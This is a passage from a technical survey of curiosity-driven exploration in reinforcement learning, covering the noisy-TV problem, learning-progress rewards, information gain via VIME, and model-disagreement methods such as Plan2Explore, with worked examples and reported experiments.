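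*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) isolates this cause in an experiment. The world is a 30-by-30 grid, and each cell has a screen of 200 black-or-white pixels. In the left half, a cell shows the same picture on every visit, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of each other's pictures. In the right half, a cell shows new static on every visit. A model learns to predict the picture from the cell's position, and its score is its average error on the left half after 35,000 steps. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07. The agent starts in the noisy half, next to the border.

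They tried RND with two different inputs. When its networks received only the agent's position, there were 900 possible inputs, and the bonus worked like a visit count. The agent spent about 50% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, and the model's error fell to 2.22. When the networks received the picture instead, the agent spent 1.3% of those steps there, and the error ended at 6.84, little better than guessing. Everything else was the same, so RND's resistance to noise depends on whether someone has already removed the noise from its input.

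### Paying for improvement

The size of an error does not reveal its cause, but a fall in the error shows that there was something to learn. That was the idea behind Schmidhuber's second proposal in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang tested a simple one-step version of it:

r = error before training − error after training

Both errors are measured on the same transition, one before a training step and one after. The agent gets a high reward in a room that the model is learning quickly and no reward in a room the model has mastered, where no error is left to remove.

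The coin should give no reward either, but it does when the model is tested on the same flip it just trained on, because fitting that flip looks like learning. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and the coin lands heads, a squared error of 0.25. Training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome, to 0.55. The error on that flip is now 0.45² = 0.2025, so the reward, which is the drop in error, is 0.0475. Tails would have given the same reward. But the model's average error on the next flip has risen from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.05² = 0.2525.

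In the grid, this reward did far better than raw prediction error, which led the agent into the static, where it stayed. But the model's final error was 2.94, higher than the 2.35 from random movement. Random movement works unusually well here because the grid has no walls and the learnable half is next to the starting cell. Bhaskara and Wang expect random movement to do much worse in a maze.

Burda and colleagues raised another objection in the RND paper. They said that methods based on improvement avoid the errors caused by noise and inadequate models, but tend to be computationally demanding and hard to scale. Two recent methods address both difficulties by adding just one extra network, which learns how large the model's errors usually are.

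### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compares the current model with its own previous version. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log(MSE)

MSE is the current model's mean squared error on what the agent has just observed. The second network, g, estimates the logarithm of the error the previous version of the model would have made after observation o and action a. It learns this from a queue of recent errors, so its estimate averages over many outcomes.

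For the coin, both versions of the model predict about 0.5, so the expected and actual errors are both 0.25 and the reward is zero. When the model is improving, the logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportional reduction in error, so halving the error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error was large or tiny.

The paper also shows that, under its assumptions, the reward is never smaller than a fixed fraction of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. It calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof gives only a lower bound, so a less informative observation could still earn a larger reward than a more informative one. The proof also assumes normally distributed noise of constant variance, and it averages over the model's possible parameters, whereas the algorithm averages over recent experience. The proof is a reason to expect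 the method to work, but experiments have to show whether it does.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits. An image of 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of 1 by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method, AMA, which subtracts its own estimate of the randomness from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave higher rewards for the random images until then. An agent using AMA would have gone to the random images first and left them later than an agent using LPM.

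Another experiment placed the agent in a 3D maze with three rooms, 2,176 reachable states and no task reward. LPM reached the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434), and also when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from the states already seen in the episode was narrowly ahead, with 1,276. In the car task, the noisy action cut LPM's coverage from 77% to 67% and RND's from 46% to 28%. Rewarding disagreement between several models gave 91% without noise and 61% with it. LPM's lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied widely. Without noise, LPM explored less than most of the other methods.

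On three Atari games, the experimenters added idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM's score dropped by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, and barely changed on Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored best on the ordinary version of Space Invaders lost its entire score with the photographs added. None of the three games is among the seven that researchers usually list as hard to explore, so these results are better evidence of resistance to noise than of exploration.

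LPM takes about as much compute as AMA and much less than methods that train several models. It needs a model that predicts the next observation, which meant generating whole images in the maze and Atari experiments.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious reward, the improvement in the model's predictions on everything the agent has seen so far. Computing it directly would mean re-testing the model on its whole history at every step, but the sum of these rewards simplifies if future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Suppose the error on one transition falls from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.1. The improvements of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to the first error minus the last. Each visit therefore contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

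Nobody knows that final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The reward is

r = current error − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

For the coin, the critic learns that an error of 0.25 will remain, and the reward falls to zero. For a room with fixed features, the critic's estimate of the remaining error falls towards zero as the model learns, and the agent is rewarded for the error it can still remove. Both of Schmidhuber's rewards are special cases. Setting the estimate to zero gives prediction error, and setting it to the error after one training step gives the one-step reward for progress.

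The grid results are averages over five runs. The last column shows how much of the final 5,000 steps the agent spent in the learnable half.

| Reward | Model's final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | About 0% |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
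| RND on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Curiosity-Critic was also faster. Its model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on the position. The critic's estimate for the static was within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the model had learned the pictures. Bhaskara and Wang expected this, because learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it.

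Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the results. The visit-count agent spent more time there than the random agent, yet its model ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang say that counting wastes visits on static, but the random agent wasted more. A simpler critic that kept a separate estimate for each cell reached an error of 1.91 with only 32% of its time in the learnable half. The order or pattern of the visits must also matter, but the experiment does not show how.

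The evidence is also narrow. The grid was the only test environment, and every experiment ran on a laptop. At each step, the policy compared the recent rewards of the neighbouring cells and usually moved to the best one, so it never had to plan a route to a distant reward. The critic adds little computation, but it learns from the error just after each training step, not from the error at the end of training. Where the model learns slowly, the critic's estimate will stay close to the current error, and the agent will receive little reward for staying with a problem that it could eventually solve.

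That weakness applies to learning progress in general. A reward that subtracts whatever the model cannot learn treats the pseudorandom generator just like the coin. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as efficient, because a limited model should spend its time on what it can learn. But the agent also gives up on anything that only a larger model could learn, and on anything that takes long effort before the first improvement.

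Rewarding progress also means that the agent has to keep reaching new things, because it uses up each source of reward by learning it. With a reward for prediction error, it could keep earning reward from one noisy TV for as long as it had access to it.

### Features that ignore the noise

Another approach still rewards unpredictability but measures it in features that leave out the noise. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a network to match each state and action with a state that came later in the same run, picked from a batch that also contains states from elsewhere. The agent earns more reward when the later state is far, in the network's features, from what would be expected given its current state and action.

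Static that changes at every step doesn't help the network tell which later state belongs to which run, so training doesn't reward encoding it. Mohamed and colleagues tested this on a 256-by-256 grid with a region of noisy-TV states. The agent still covered the whole grid, and they saw no sign that the noise made exploration worse.

A TV that stays on each randomly chosen channel for a while, as in Burda and colleagues' maze, would be a harder test. The current channel would then help to identify the states that follow, so training would encourage the network to encode it. The agent still could not predict the next channel, so changing channels could become rewarding again.

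## Information gain as a reward, and how VIME estimates it

A reward for learning progress depends on a guess about how much of an error practice will remove. With information gain, the agent instead keeps a probability for every hypothesis about how its environment works, and its reward is how far each observation moves those probabilities. This is easy to calculate for a coin, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a simulated robot whose dynamics only a neural network can represent. VIME is the best-known way of approximating it.

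### Surprise with the noise taken out

Let θ (theta) stand for whatever the agent does not know about the dynamics, such as a coin's probability of landing heads. The agent starts with the belief p(θ), acts, sees an outcome o and updates its belief to p(θ | o), the probability of θ given o. Its reward is the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one:

reward = Σ p(θ | o) × log₂ [p(θ | o) / p(θ)]

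The sum runs over all hypotheses. When the agent is choosing an action it has not yet seen o, so it needs the average reward over the outcomes it expects. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, derive this average in a few lines. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets equals p(o | θ) / p(o), which is the probability that hypothesis θ gives to the outcome, divided by the probability that the agent gives to it overall. The average is then

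expected reward = Σ p(o, θ) × log₂ [p(o | θ) / p(o)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcome and hypothesis. This quantity is the mutual information between the next outcome and θ. Splitting the logarithm turns it into a difference between two entropies:

expected reward = H(o) − H(o | θ)

H(o) is the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome. H(o | θ) is the aleatoric part, which would remain on average if the agent knew θ. The expected reward is the difference between the two, which is the epistemic part. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, build a reward on the same difference and describe maximizing it as seeking "exactly the surprise the model can explain away".

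The equality holds only for a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, as *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) points out. The average must also be over the outcomes the agent itself predicts. An agent with badly wrong beliefs can earn much more reward than it expected.

The reward also depends on what the beliefs are about. Belikov considers an agent rewarded for learning the current state of the world instead of its rules. Each throw of a fair die earns this agent log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, because it learns which face is up, so it could throw the die forever. VIME avoids this problem by measuring changes in beliefs about the dynamics. An agent that already knows the die is fair learns nothing about its dynamics from another throw.

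### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose the agent finds a coin and considers every probability of heads, from 0 to 1, equally likely. It expects heads half the time, so H(o) is 1 bit. If it knew the coin's bias, its uncertainty about the flip would be between 0 bits (for a coin that always lands the same way) and 1 bit (for a fair one), averaging 0.72 bits over all biases. The expected information gain from the first flip is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

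If the first flip lands heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip, and H(o) falls to 0.92 bits. The average uncertainty for a known bias is still 0.72 bits, so the expected reward for the second flip is 0.20 bits. The outcome is nearly as surprising as before, but the expected reward has fallen by almost a third. On average, it falls to 0.15 bits for the third flip and to less than 0.001 bits for the thousandth.

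Over 1,000 flips, the agent can expect about 726 bits of surprise, of which about 4.4 bits are information and the rest is noise.

### How much there is to learn

Information gain has a property that prediction error lacks: when the list of hypotheses is discrete, the expected total has a ceiling. The chain rule of information theory states that the information that a whole run of outcomes carries about θ is the sum of the expected gains at each step, as long as each gain takes into account everything the agent has already seen. So for any policy and any number of steps T,

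expected total = H(θ) − H(θ | everything seen in T steps) ≤ H(θ)

The inequality holds because the entropy left at the end cannot be negative, so the agent's expected total information gain cannot exceed the entropy at the start.

Suppose one of the ten rooms hides a switch, each room is equally likely, and a search always finds it. The prior has an entropy of 3.32 bits. If the first room is empty, the agent's reward is log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits, and if the second is also empty, the reward is log₂(9/8) = 0.17 bits. If the switch is in the third room, finding it gives a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, for a total of 3.32. The total is the same for every order of search. Discounting gives the agent a reason to search sooner, but the rooms give no more reward once it has found the switch.

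With noisy evidence, the ceiling applies only to the average, so a single run can exceed it. For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the prior entropy is 1 bit, but heads followed by tails gives rewards of 0.08 and then 1.58 bits, or 1.67 in all. Heads shifts the agent's belief towards the wrong answer, so tails then causes a larger correction. Sun and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the distance between the agent's first belief and its latest one went up and down.

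The reward can also exceed the ceiling when the prior is bad. If the agent had given the fair coin a probability of only 1 in 100, the prior entropy would be 0.08 bits, but tails on the first flip would give a reward of 6.6 bits, about eighty times as much.

The ceiling also disappears when the hypotheses form a continuum. A coin's bias is a number with endless decimal places, and Sun and colleagues note that the expected total information gain grows with the logarithm of the number of flips, without limit. But the growth is very slow. A million flips give about 9.4 bits, only 5 more than the first thousand.

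Discounting normally makes the sum finite even then, but Sun and colleagues construct an exception. They imagine a series of slot machines in which machine n has n possible outcomes and the first pull gives an information gain of roughly log n. If bigger machines become available fast enough, the discounted total is infinite. They conclude that the objective makes sense only if there is a limit on the total information in the environment or on how fast it grows.

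In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) show that the finite case can cover every environment a computer program could simulate, using a prior weighted towards short programs so that its entropy is finite. Their agent pursues a task but also goes on exploratory expeditions, and it is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. They prove that the probability of exploring falls to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. An agent with no task would run out of reward in such a world, which bears on whether a wish to learn can keep an agent going indefinitely.

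### From a coin to a neural network

Computing the best plan is harder than computing the information gain of one action. Sun and colleagues define an action's value as its immediate expected gain plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, so an agent may take an uninformative step to reach an informative place. The exact calculation branches on every action and every observation, so with two actions and ten possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means about 10¹³ branches.

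In Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), Houthooft and colleagues add the information gain from each step to the task's reward and train the policy on the sum with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Caron and colleagues credit them as the first to use an information-gain bonus in this way, with a neural network as the model.

VIME's network has to represent beliefs as well as make predictions. An ordinary network has a single value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. VIME uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a bell curve (a Gaussian) for each weight, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A wide curve means that the weight's value is still uncertain given the data. To make a prediction, the program draws a value for every weight from its curve and runs the resulting network. Repeated draws give different predictions wherever the beliefs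 are uncertain.

For the simulated cheetah, the network takes 20 numbers for the state and 6 for the action, and has two hidden layers of 64 units each. It has about 7,000 weights, and the true posterior is a distribution over all their combinations. Bayes' rule requires an integral over that whole space, which nobody can compute. Houthooft and colleagues use variational inference instead. They choose a simple family of distributions, which treats every weight as independent of the others, and find the member closest to the true posterior.

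Finding the closest member without knowing the true posterior sounds circular, but an identity makes it possible. If q is the approximate belief,

log p(data) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ true posterior)

L(q), the variational lower bound, is the average log-probability that networks drawn from q give to the data, minus the KL divergence between q and the prior. The left side does not depend on q, so raising L(q) brings q closer to the true posterior by the same amount. The agent stores its last 100,000 transitions in a pool, and after every round of play it takes 500 training steps on small random samples from the pool to raise L(q).

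### Scoring one transition

The reward for a transition should be the KL divergence between the beliefs before and after seeing it. Fully retraining the network for each transition would take far too long, so VIME estimates how that transition alone would change the belief. The objective for the new belief balances making the observed state more probable against staying close to the current belief. VIME takes a single step on this objective, using its slope and the curvature of the KL term.

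Because the weights are independent, the calculation splits into one small sum per weight. If a weight's curve has standard deviation σ, and g is the slope that measures how hard the new observation pulls on its mean, then

shift of the mean = λ × σ² × g

contribution to the reward ≈ ½ × λ² × σ² × g²

where λ is a step size, which Houthooft and colleagues set to 0.01. The width of each curve can change too and adds a similar term. The reward is the sum over all weights.

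A weight therefore contributes a lot only when it is uncertain and the observation pulls on it strongly. If g is 2 and σ is 0.5, the weight contributes 0.00005. If more data narrows σ to 0.05, the same pull contributes a hundredth of that. This is why the reward for watching a television showing static should fade. The static keeps pulling on the weights because each frame is unpredictable, but the pulls cancel out over time and the curves narrow.

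The agent discards each estimated update and scores every transition in a batch of 5,000 steps against the same starting belief, which changes only when the agent trains on the pool. The chain rule therefore doesn't apply, because it requires each gain to be measured from a belief that includes the earlier transitions. Ten flips of the coin of unknown bias give 1.23 bits together, but scoring each one as if it were the first would give about 2.8. An exact version of VIME's bonus would similarly overcount any experience that repeats within a batch.

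### Dividing by the median

As the model learns, the KL values shrink towards zero, and the bonus would shrink with them. Houthooft and colleagues prevent this by dividing each value by a typical recent one, the median KL from earlier runs averaged over a fixed number of them:

total reward = task reward + η × KL / median of past KL values

A typical KL might be 0.02 early in training and 0.0002 later. In both cases, a transition twice as informative as usual earns a bonus of 2η. The bonus depends on how informative a transition is compared with others, and no longer on how much is left to learn.

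One reason to want this comes from Achiam and Sastry's *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They tested a learning-progress bonus on MountainCar, a task where a car has to escape a valley. The model learned the car's simple dynamics so quickly that the bonus dropped to exactly zero, and the agent did badly at the task. A bonus that accurately measures what is left to learn can therefore fall to zero before the agent has found anything useful.

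A reviewer for NeurIPS 2016, which published VIME, raised the drawback by asking what happens once the model has converged. The reviewer wrote that at best the bonus is 1 everywhere and changes nothing, and at worst it divides one tiny number by another and becomes noise. Houthooft and colleagues argue in the paper that the differences between KL values vanish once the model is fully learned, which addresses the constant bonus better than the noise.

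The division also removes the limit on the total bonus. Total information gain over a run can't exceed what there was to learn, but a bonus that is typically about η per step adds up to about η times the number of steps. When an episode can end early, even a constant bonus gives the agent a reason to stay alive that has nothing to do with learning, because each extra step earns a little more. So if an agent trained with VIME's bonus avoided the end of an episode, that would be weak evidence that it valued information. Caron and colleagues want an exploration bonus to fade to zero, and VIME's does not.

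### Compression progress

Schmidhuber proposed another measure of curiosity, compression progress. A model that predicts well can also compress, since an event with probability p needs only log₂(1/p) bits to record. Suppose that 100 flips of a coin gave 90 heads. A model that expects a fair coin needs 100 bits to record them, while one that expects heads nine times in ten needs about 47. An agent that replaced the first model with the second would earn a reward of 53 bits, minus the extra cost of describing the better model. Compression progress is this saving on the agent's past experience:

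progress = length of the history under the old model − length under the new model

Houthooft and colleagues show how closely this matches information gain. The negative of the variational lower bound is itself a description length, because it counts the bits for the data given the weights plus the bits for the weights. Compression progress is then the rise in L(q) on the same history when the belief changes. The identity for L(q) turns this rise into the old belief's distance from the true posterior minus the new belief's distance. If the new belief matches the posterior exactly, its distance is zero, and what remains is

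progress = KL(old belief ‖ new belief)

Information gain is the same divergence with the two beliefs swapped. The two are almost equal for small changes in belief, and Houthooft and colleagues saw no significant difference in their experiments. They can differ greatly for large changes: when a flip of tails proves a coin fair, information gain is finite but the other divergence is infinite.

### The experiments

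The main test used the three sparse-reward tasks on which agents exploring with plain random noise had almost never succeeded: the car in the valley (MountainCar), the pole (CartPoleSwingup) and the running cheetah (HalfCheetah). Houthooft and colleagues trained all the agents with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. They ran each method with ten random seeds and plotted the median.

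A bonus for the squared prediction error of the same Bayesian network also did badly. With VIME, the agent reached the goal in most cases. On MountainCar, the agent that relied on random noise stayed in a small cluster of states around its starting point, while the VIME agent spread out much further. A high value of the weight η made the agent put exploring ahead of the task, and a very low one left it no better than random noise, but a wide range between these extremes worked.

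They also tried SwimmerGather, where a two-link robot has to collect apples and avoid bombs. The robot must learn to swim before it can reach anything, and VIME's agent learned coordinated movement without any reward for it. This result is less certain than the others, because Achiam and Sastry report that VIME's curve comes from two seeds, not ten.

On tasks with frequent rewards, VIME helped in most cases when added to TRPO and two other algorithms. It was unnecessary on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole that is already upright, because ordinary training finds the best solution without it.

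Later papers compared VIME with bonuses that take less computation. *#Exploration* (2016) sorts states into bins with a hash function and rewards the agent for reaching rarely visited bins. It did about as well as VIME on MountainCar, worse on HalfCheetah and better on SwimmerGather. *EX2* (2017) trains a classifier to tell a new state from old ones, and treats the state as novel if the classifier can do this easily. Its comparison includes a Doom maze where the agent starts in the room furthest from the goal.

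| Task | TRPO, no bonus | Hash counts | VIME | EX2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0.5 | 98.0 | 173.2 |
| SwimmerGather | 0 | 0.258 | 0.196 | 0.240 |
| Doom maze | 0.250 | 0.331 | 0.443 | 0.788 |

VIME did better than no bonus on all three tasks but was not the best method on any of them. The experimenters left it out of their Atari tests because it needed too much computation. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that, on a gathering task, VIME needed more than 25 million transitions to match what the paper's own agent, which learns skills at two levels, reached in a few million.

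Achiam and Sastry tested whether the benchmark tasks needed curiosity. They replaced the bonus with one from a model that had random weights and was never trained, so it could not measure surprise or information. Agents with this bonus solved MountainCar but failed on most of the other tasks. VIME's success on MountainCar therefore does not show that information gain was the reason.

They also tested surprise, −log p of the next state, as a bonus, using a model that learns how variable each outcome is. With this bonus, the agent learned HalfCheetah faster than with VIME, did worse on CartPoleSwingup, and reached about the same median on SwimmerGather with more variation between runs. On a laptop, 15 rounds of training took 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME, 3 minutes 23 seconds with the surprise bonus, and 1 minute 51 seconds with neither. VIME's bonus added about three times as much time as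 the surprise bonus because it needs a separate backward pass through the network, which computes the slopes, for every transition.

The close result between surprise and information gain is less puzzling because, as Achiam and Sastry note, these control tasks are deterministic. When nothing is random, H(o | θ) is zero and, in principle, the expected information gain equals the expected surprise. So the tasks could not show information gain's theoretical advantage, which is that it ignores noise. The results are good evidence that VIME explores, but almost no evidence that it would ignore a television showing random images.

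Another NeurIPS reviewer raised a more basic objection. Suppose that one action gives a reward of exactly 10 and another gives an unknown reward of at most 9. An agent with an information bonus will try the second action to learn its reward, although the answer cannot change which action is better. An agent that maximized only the task reward, while properly tracking its uncertainty, would never try it. For an agent with a task, the only good reply I find is that such planning takes too much computation to do exactly. The objection does not apply to an agent whose only objective is to learn, because that agent should take the second action.

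### Better beliefs, then cheaper ones

VIME's reward can only be as accurate as the beliefs it is computed from, and treating every weight as independent is a crude assumption. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) replaced that assumption with a matrix-variate Gaussian, which also represents how the weights within a layer vary together, and kept the rest of VIME and the policy training unchanged. The new version explored considerably more efficiently than the original on sparse versions of CartPoleSwingup, MountainCar and a double-pendulum task, with ten seeds each.

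They attribute the gain to better estimates of uncertainty, and a separate test supports this explanation. On Boston housing data, the correlation between the network's uncertainty and that of a slow but accurate reference method rose from 0.72 to 0.89. But using uncertainty to choose which data points to learn from next sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random. This happened even with the reference method, whose error on a data set about concrete was 11.5 with chosen points and 10.6 with random ones.

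*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (Barron, Ben Amor and Obst, 2018) reduces the amount of computation. Its Bayesian model predicts the features that the agent's value function has already learned, instead of the raw state. On a walking task, this cut the multiplications per update from 26,240 to 14,080. The agent did slightly better than with VIME on most tasks, though with only three seeds. On a four-legged walker with frequent rewards, the agent did slightly worse with either bonus than without one.

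Later methods mostly gave up on updating a belief for every transition. *VASE* (2019) names the forward and backward pass for each reward as the cause of VIME's slow training. The way out is to bound the information gain by something easier to measure. Suppose that the next state is a single number, that its noise is Gaussian with variance v, and that the predictions of the plausible models have variance u. The agent's total variance is then u + v. For a given variance, no distribution has more entropy than a Gaussian, so

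expected information gain ≤ ½ log₂(1 + u/v)

If the models differ as much as the noise does (u equals v), an observation gives at most half a bit of information. If u is a hundredth of v, it gives at most about 0.007 bits. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses the same fact about Gaussians to prove that the information gained over a run is at most a sum of the model's epistemic uncertainties at each step. An agent can therefore seek out places where u is large, without computing how each observation would change its beliefs.

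More recent work also addresses the double counting in VIME's batches. In *CIG* (2026), agents explore with no extrinsic reward and train their policies on short runs imagined inside a world model. The reward accounts for both the agent's stored experience and the earlier steps of the imagined run, so observing the same thing twice in one run should bring less reward the second time. An older method, TIP, also did this, but its type of model limits it to states described by a few numbers. Furutanpey and Dustdar don't model the next state. They use an approximate visit count for the epistemic part of the reward and subtract a penalty for noise.

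The most widely used shortcut estimates u directly, by training several forward models on the same experience and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

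## Model disagreement and planning ahead: Plan2Explore

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta showed in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) that disagreement among several forward models can serve on its own as a curiosity reward. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues put the same reward inside a world model in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), so their agent, Plan2Explore, can look for places worth exploring many steps before it reaches them.

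### Five models and their spread

Pathak and colleagues train five forward models, which predict features of the next observation and start from different random weights. Each trains on its own sample of the agent's experience, drawn at random with replacement, so some transitions turn up twice in a sample and others are missing. The reward is the average squared distance between the five predictions and their mean:

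r = (1/5) Σ ‖f_k(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here f_k(x, a) is what model k predicts after observation x and action a, and f̄(x, a) is the average of the five predictions.

Suppose each model of a fair coin predicts the share of heads in its own sample. After ten flips with six heads, the five samples might contain 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 heads, so the models predict 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is 0.02. After 1,000 flips the samples hardly differ, so the models nearly agree and the reward is typically about 0.0002. The squared error on the next flip is still about 0.25, because all five models predict a value near 0.5 and each flip is either 0 or 1.

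The method comes from active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. One old strategy trains a committee of models and picks the example on which their predictions differ most. Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the five models' errors, which did significantly worse. If the truth is 0.5 and two models predict 0 and 1, their errors are equal, so the variance of the errors is zero even though the models disagree.

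They also give an example of difficulty without randomness, in which a robot arm plays with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but their final positions are so hard to predict that an agent rewarded for prediction error could keep playing with them. If all five models settle on the same average guess, disagreement stops rewarding this play, as learning progress would, even though a better model could learn to predict the keys.

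### Scoring an action before taking it

An agent can use disagreement to score an action it has not taken, because the formula does not include the actual next observation. Prediction error requires that observation, and so does the information gain that VIME computes, which Caron and colleagues note the agent knows only in retrospect. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) calls the older methods reactive, because the agent finds something novel by chance and then decides to explore it further. Its method, MAX, scores planned actions by how far the forecasts of several models diverge. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) also uses disagreement to predict how uncertain the agent will be in states it has never visited.

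Disagreement also makes training easier. In reinforcement learning, the agent normally receives only a number as its reward and has to find by trial and error which actions would raise it. Because the five models are known functions of the action, a program can calculate directly how the reward changes with the action and adjust the policy to increase disagreement. In a simulated test with a robot arm and a single object on a table, Pathak and colleagues found that an agent trained this way learned to touch the object about ten times faster than one trained on the same reward with REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method. They used the direct method only over short horizons, because models that predict images many steps ahead were still hard to train.

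### Tests with noise

The simplest test resembled the handwritten-digit test used for Learning Progress Monitoring, where what follows a 0 is predictable and what follows a 1 is random. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s however many examples the models saw, while the disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both digits.

The second test used Burda and colleagues' 3D maze with a television. Disagreement did better than prediction error in this maze, but the two did about equally well when the television was removed.

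Disagreement also beat prediction error on Atari games with randomly repeated actions, although it started more slowly on Pong. On the ordinary, nearly deterministic versions, it was as good or slightly better. Switching off random parts of a single network to produce varied predictions takes less compute than using five models, but it did worse.

These results support the argument about noise, but disagreement rewards have not always worked so well. In the car task from *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the noisy action reduced a disagreement-rewarded agent's coverage by a third. This may be because the models' predictions agree only on inputs similar to their training data. Each random observation is also the input for the next prediction, so an agent that keeps producing random observations keeps giving its models unfamiliar inputs.

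### Two robot arms

Pathak and colleagues then trained a real robot, a Sawyer arm with seven joints, to explore a table with three objects on it. For each action, the policy chose one of 224 × 224 points on the table, one of 16 angles, and whether to push or grasp, giving about 1.6 million possible actions. They used 20 objects for training and kept ten others for testing.

After 700 practice interactions, the disagreement policy touched an unseen object in about 67% of 80 test actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The comparison between the two trained policies is less informative than it looks, because the disagreement policy followed the slope of its reward directly, while the prediction-error policy used REINFORCE, which had already learned much more slowly in the simulated test. The prediction-error policy scored far below random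 actions, which suggests that it collapsed, so its score isn't good evidence of how good its reward was.

In *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran a different test, in which they wanted a Franka arm over a desk to collect experience with a small drawer in the corner. Their method, BEE, trains a set of classifiers to tell 50 example images of the arm at the open drawer from the robot's own experience, and plans towards whatever the classifiers rate as relevant. A second policy planned towards disagreement among five models and received no example images.

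BEE touched the drawer about ten times as often. The routes that disagreement ranked highest did not involve the drawer. In simulation, an agent using disagreement found the target object more often than one moving randomly, but in scenes with many other objects, it moved those more than the target.

The effect on later tasks was smaller. A model trained on BEE's data did 20% better at closing the real drawer, over 20 attempts. In simulation, BEE's data led to 42% success at opening a drawer, compared with 36% for disagreement. At pushing a door with five distracting towers nearby, BEE's data led to 65% success, compared with 69% for disagreement. The real robot also ran only once with each method.

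Rewarding disagreement wastes effort if the designer needs the drawer opened. But if the agent's only objective is to learn, skipping the drawer is a mistake only if the robot would have learned more from it than from what it did instead, and nothing in the reward marks a drawer as important. The arm's own movements can also keep the five models disagreeing for a long time. This probably explains part of the difference from the Sawyer experiment, where every action was a push or a grasp at a point on the table, so outcomes could differ mainly because of the objects.

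### From disagreement to information gain

Expected information gain is total uncertainty minus noise, H(o) − H(o | θ). Sekar and colleagues get from there to disagreement in three steps.

Plan2Explore first replaces the agent's belief about θ with the K trained models, each given a probability of 1/K. Second, it treats each model's forecast as a bell curve centred on its prediction, with the same variance for every model, state and action. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its variance, so H(o | θ) is constant whatever the agent does. Maximizing information gain then means maximizing H(o), the entropy of the K bell curves mixed together. This entropy is larger when the centres are further apart, because the curves overlap less. It has no exact formula, so the third step uses the variance of the centres instead, which is the disagreement reward.

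Caron and colleagues derive a version that needs neither equal variances nor the last step. If p_k is the forecast of model k and p̄ is the average forecast, then

expected information gain = (1/K) Σ KL(p_k ‖ p̄)

For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, we can use one model for each possibility. The fair model gives heads a probability of 1/2, the other gives it 1, and the average is 3/4. The formula gives 0.31 bits, the same as the exact calculation, because here the two models are the only hypotheses.

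Five neural networks are a much rougher substitute for a belief. If one of the five models must be true, an agent can learn at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits by identifying it. Suppose the models predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single observation almost always identifies the right model, so the information gain is about 2.32 bits. If the predictions are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the information gain is still about 2.32 bits, but the variance of the predictions is 100 times larger. Variance and information gain rise together only while the disagreement is small compared with the noise.

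Departing from the strict calculation seems to help. *CIG* shows that with so few models, one observation can use up nearly all the information a score can register, leaving almost nothing to reward in later steps. A simulated four-legged robot trained on a variant of CIG's reward with this limitation stopped finding new places in a maze early in training and never recovered.

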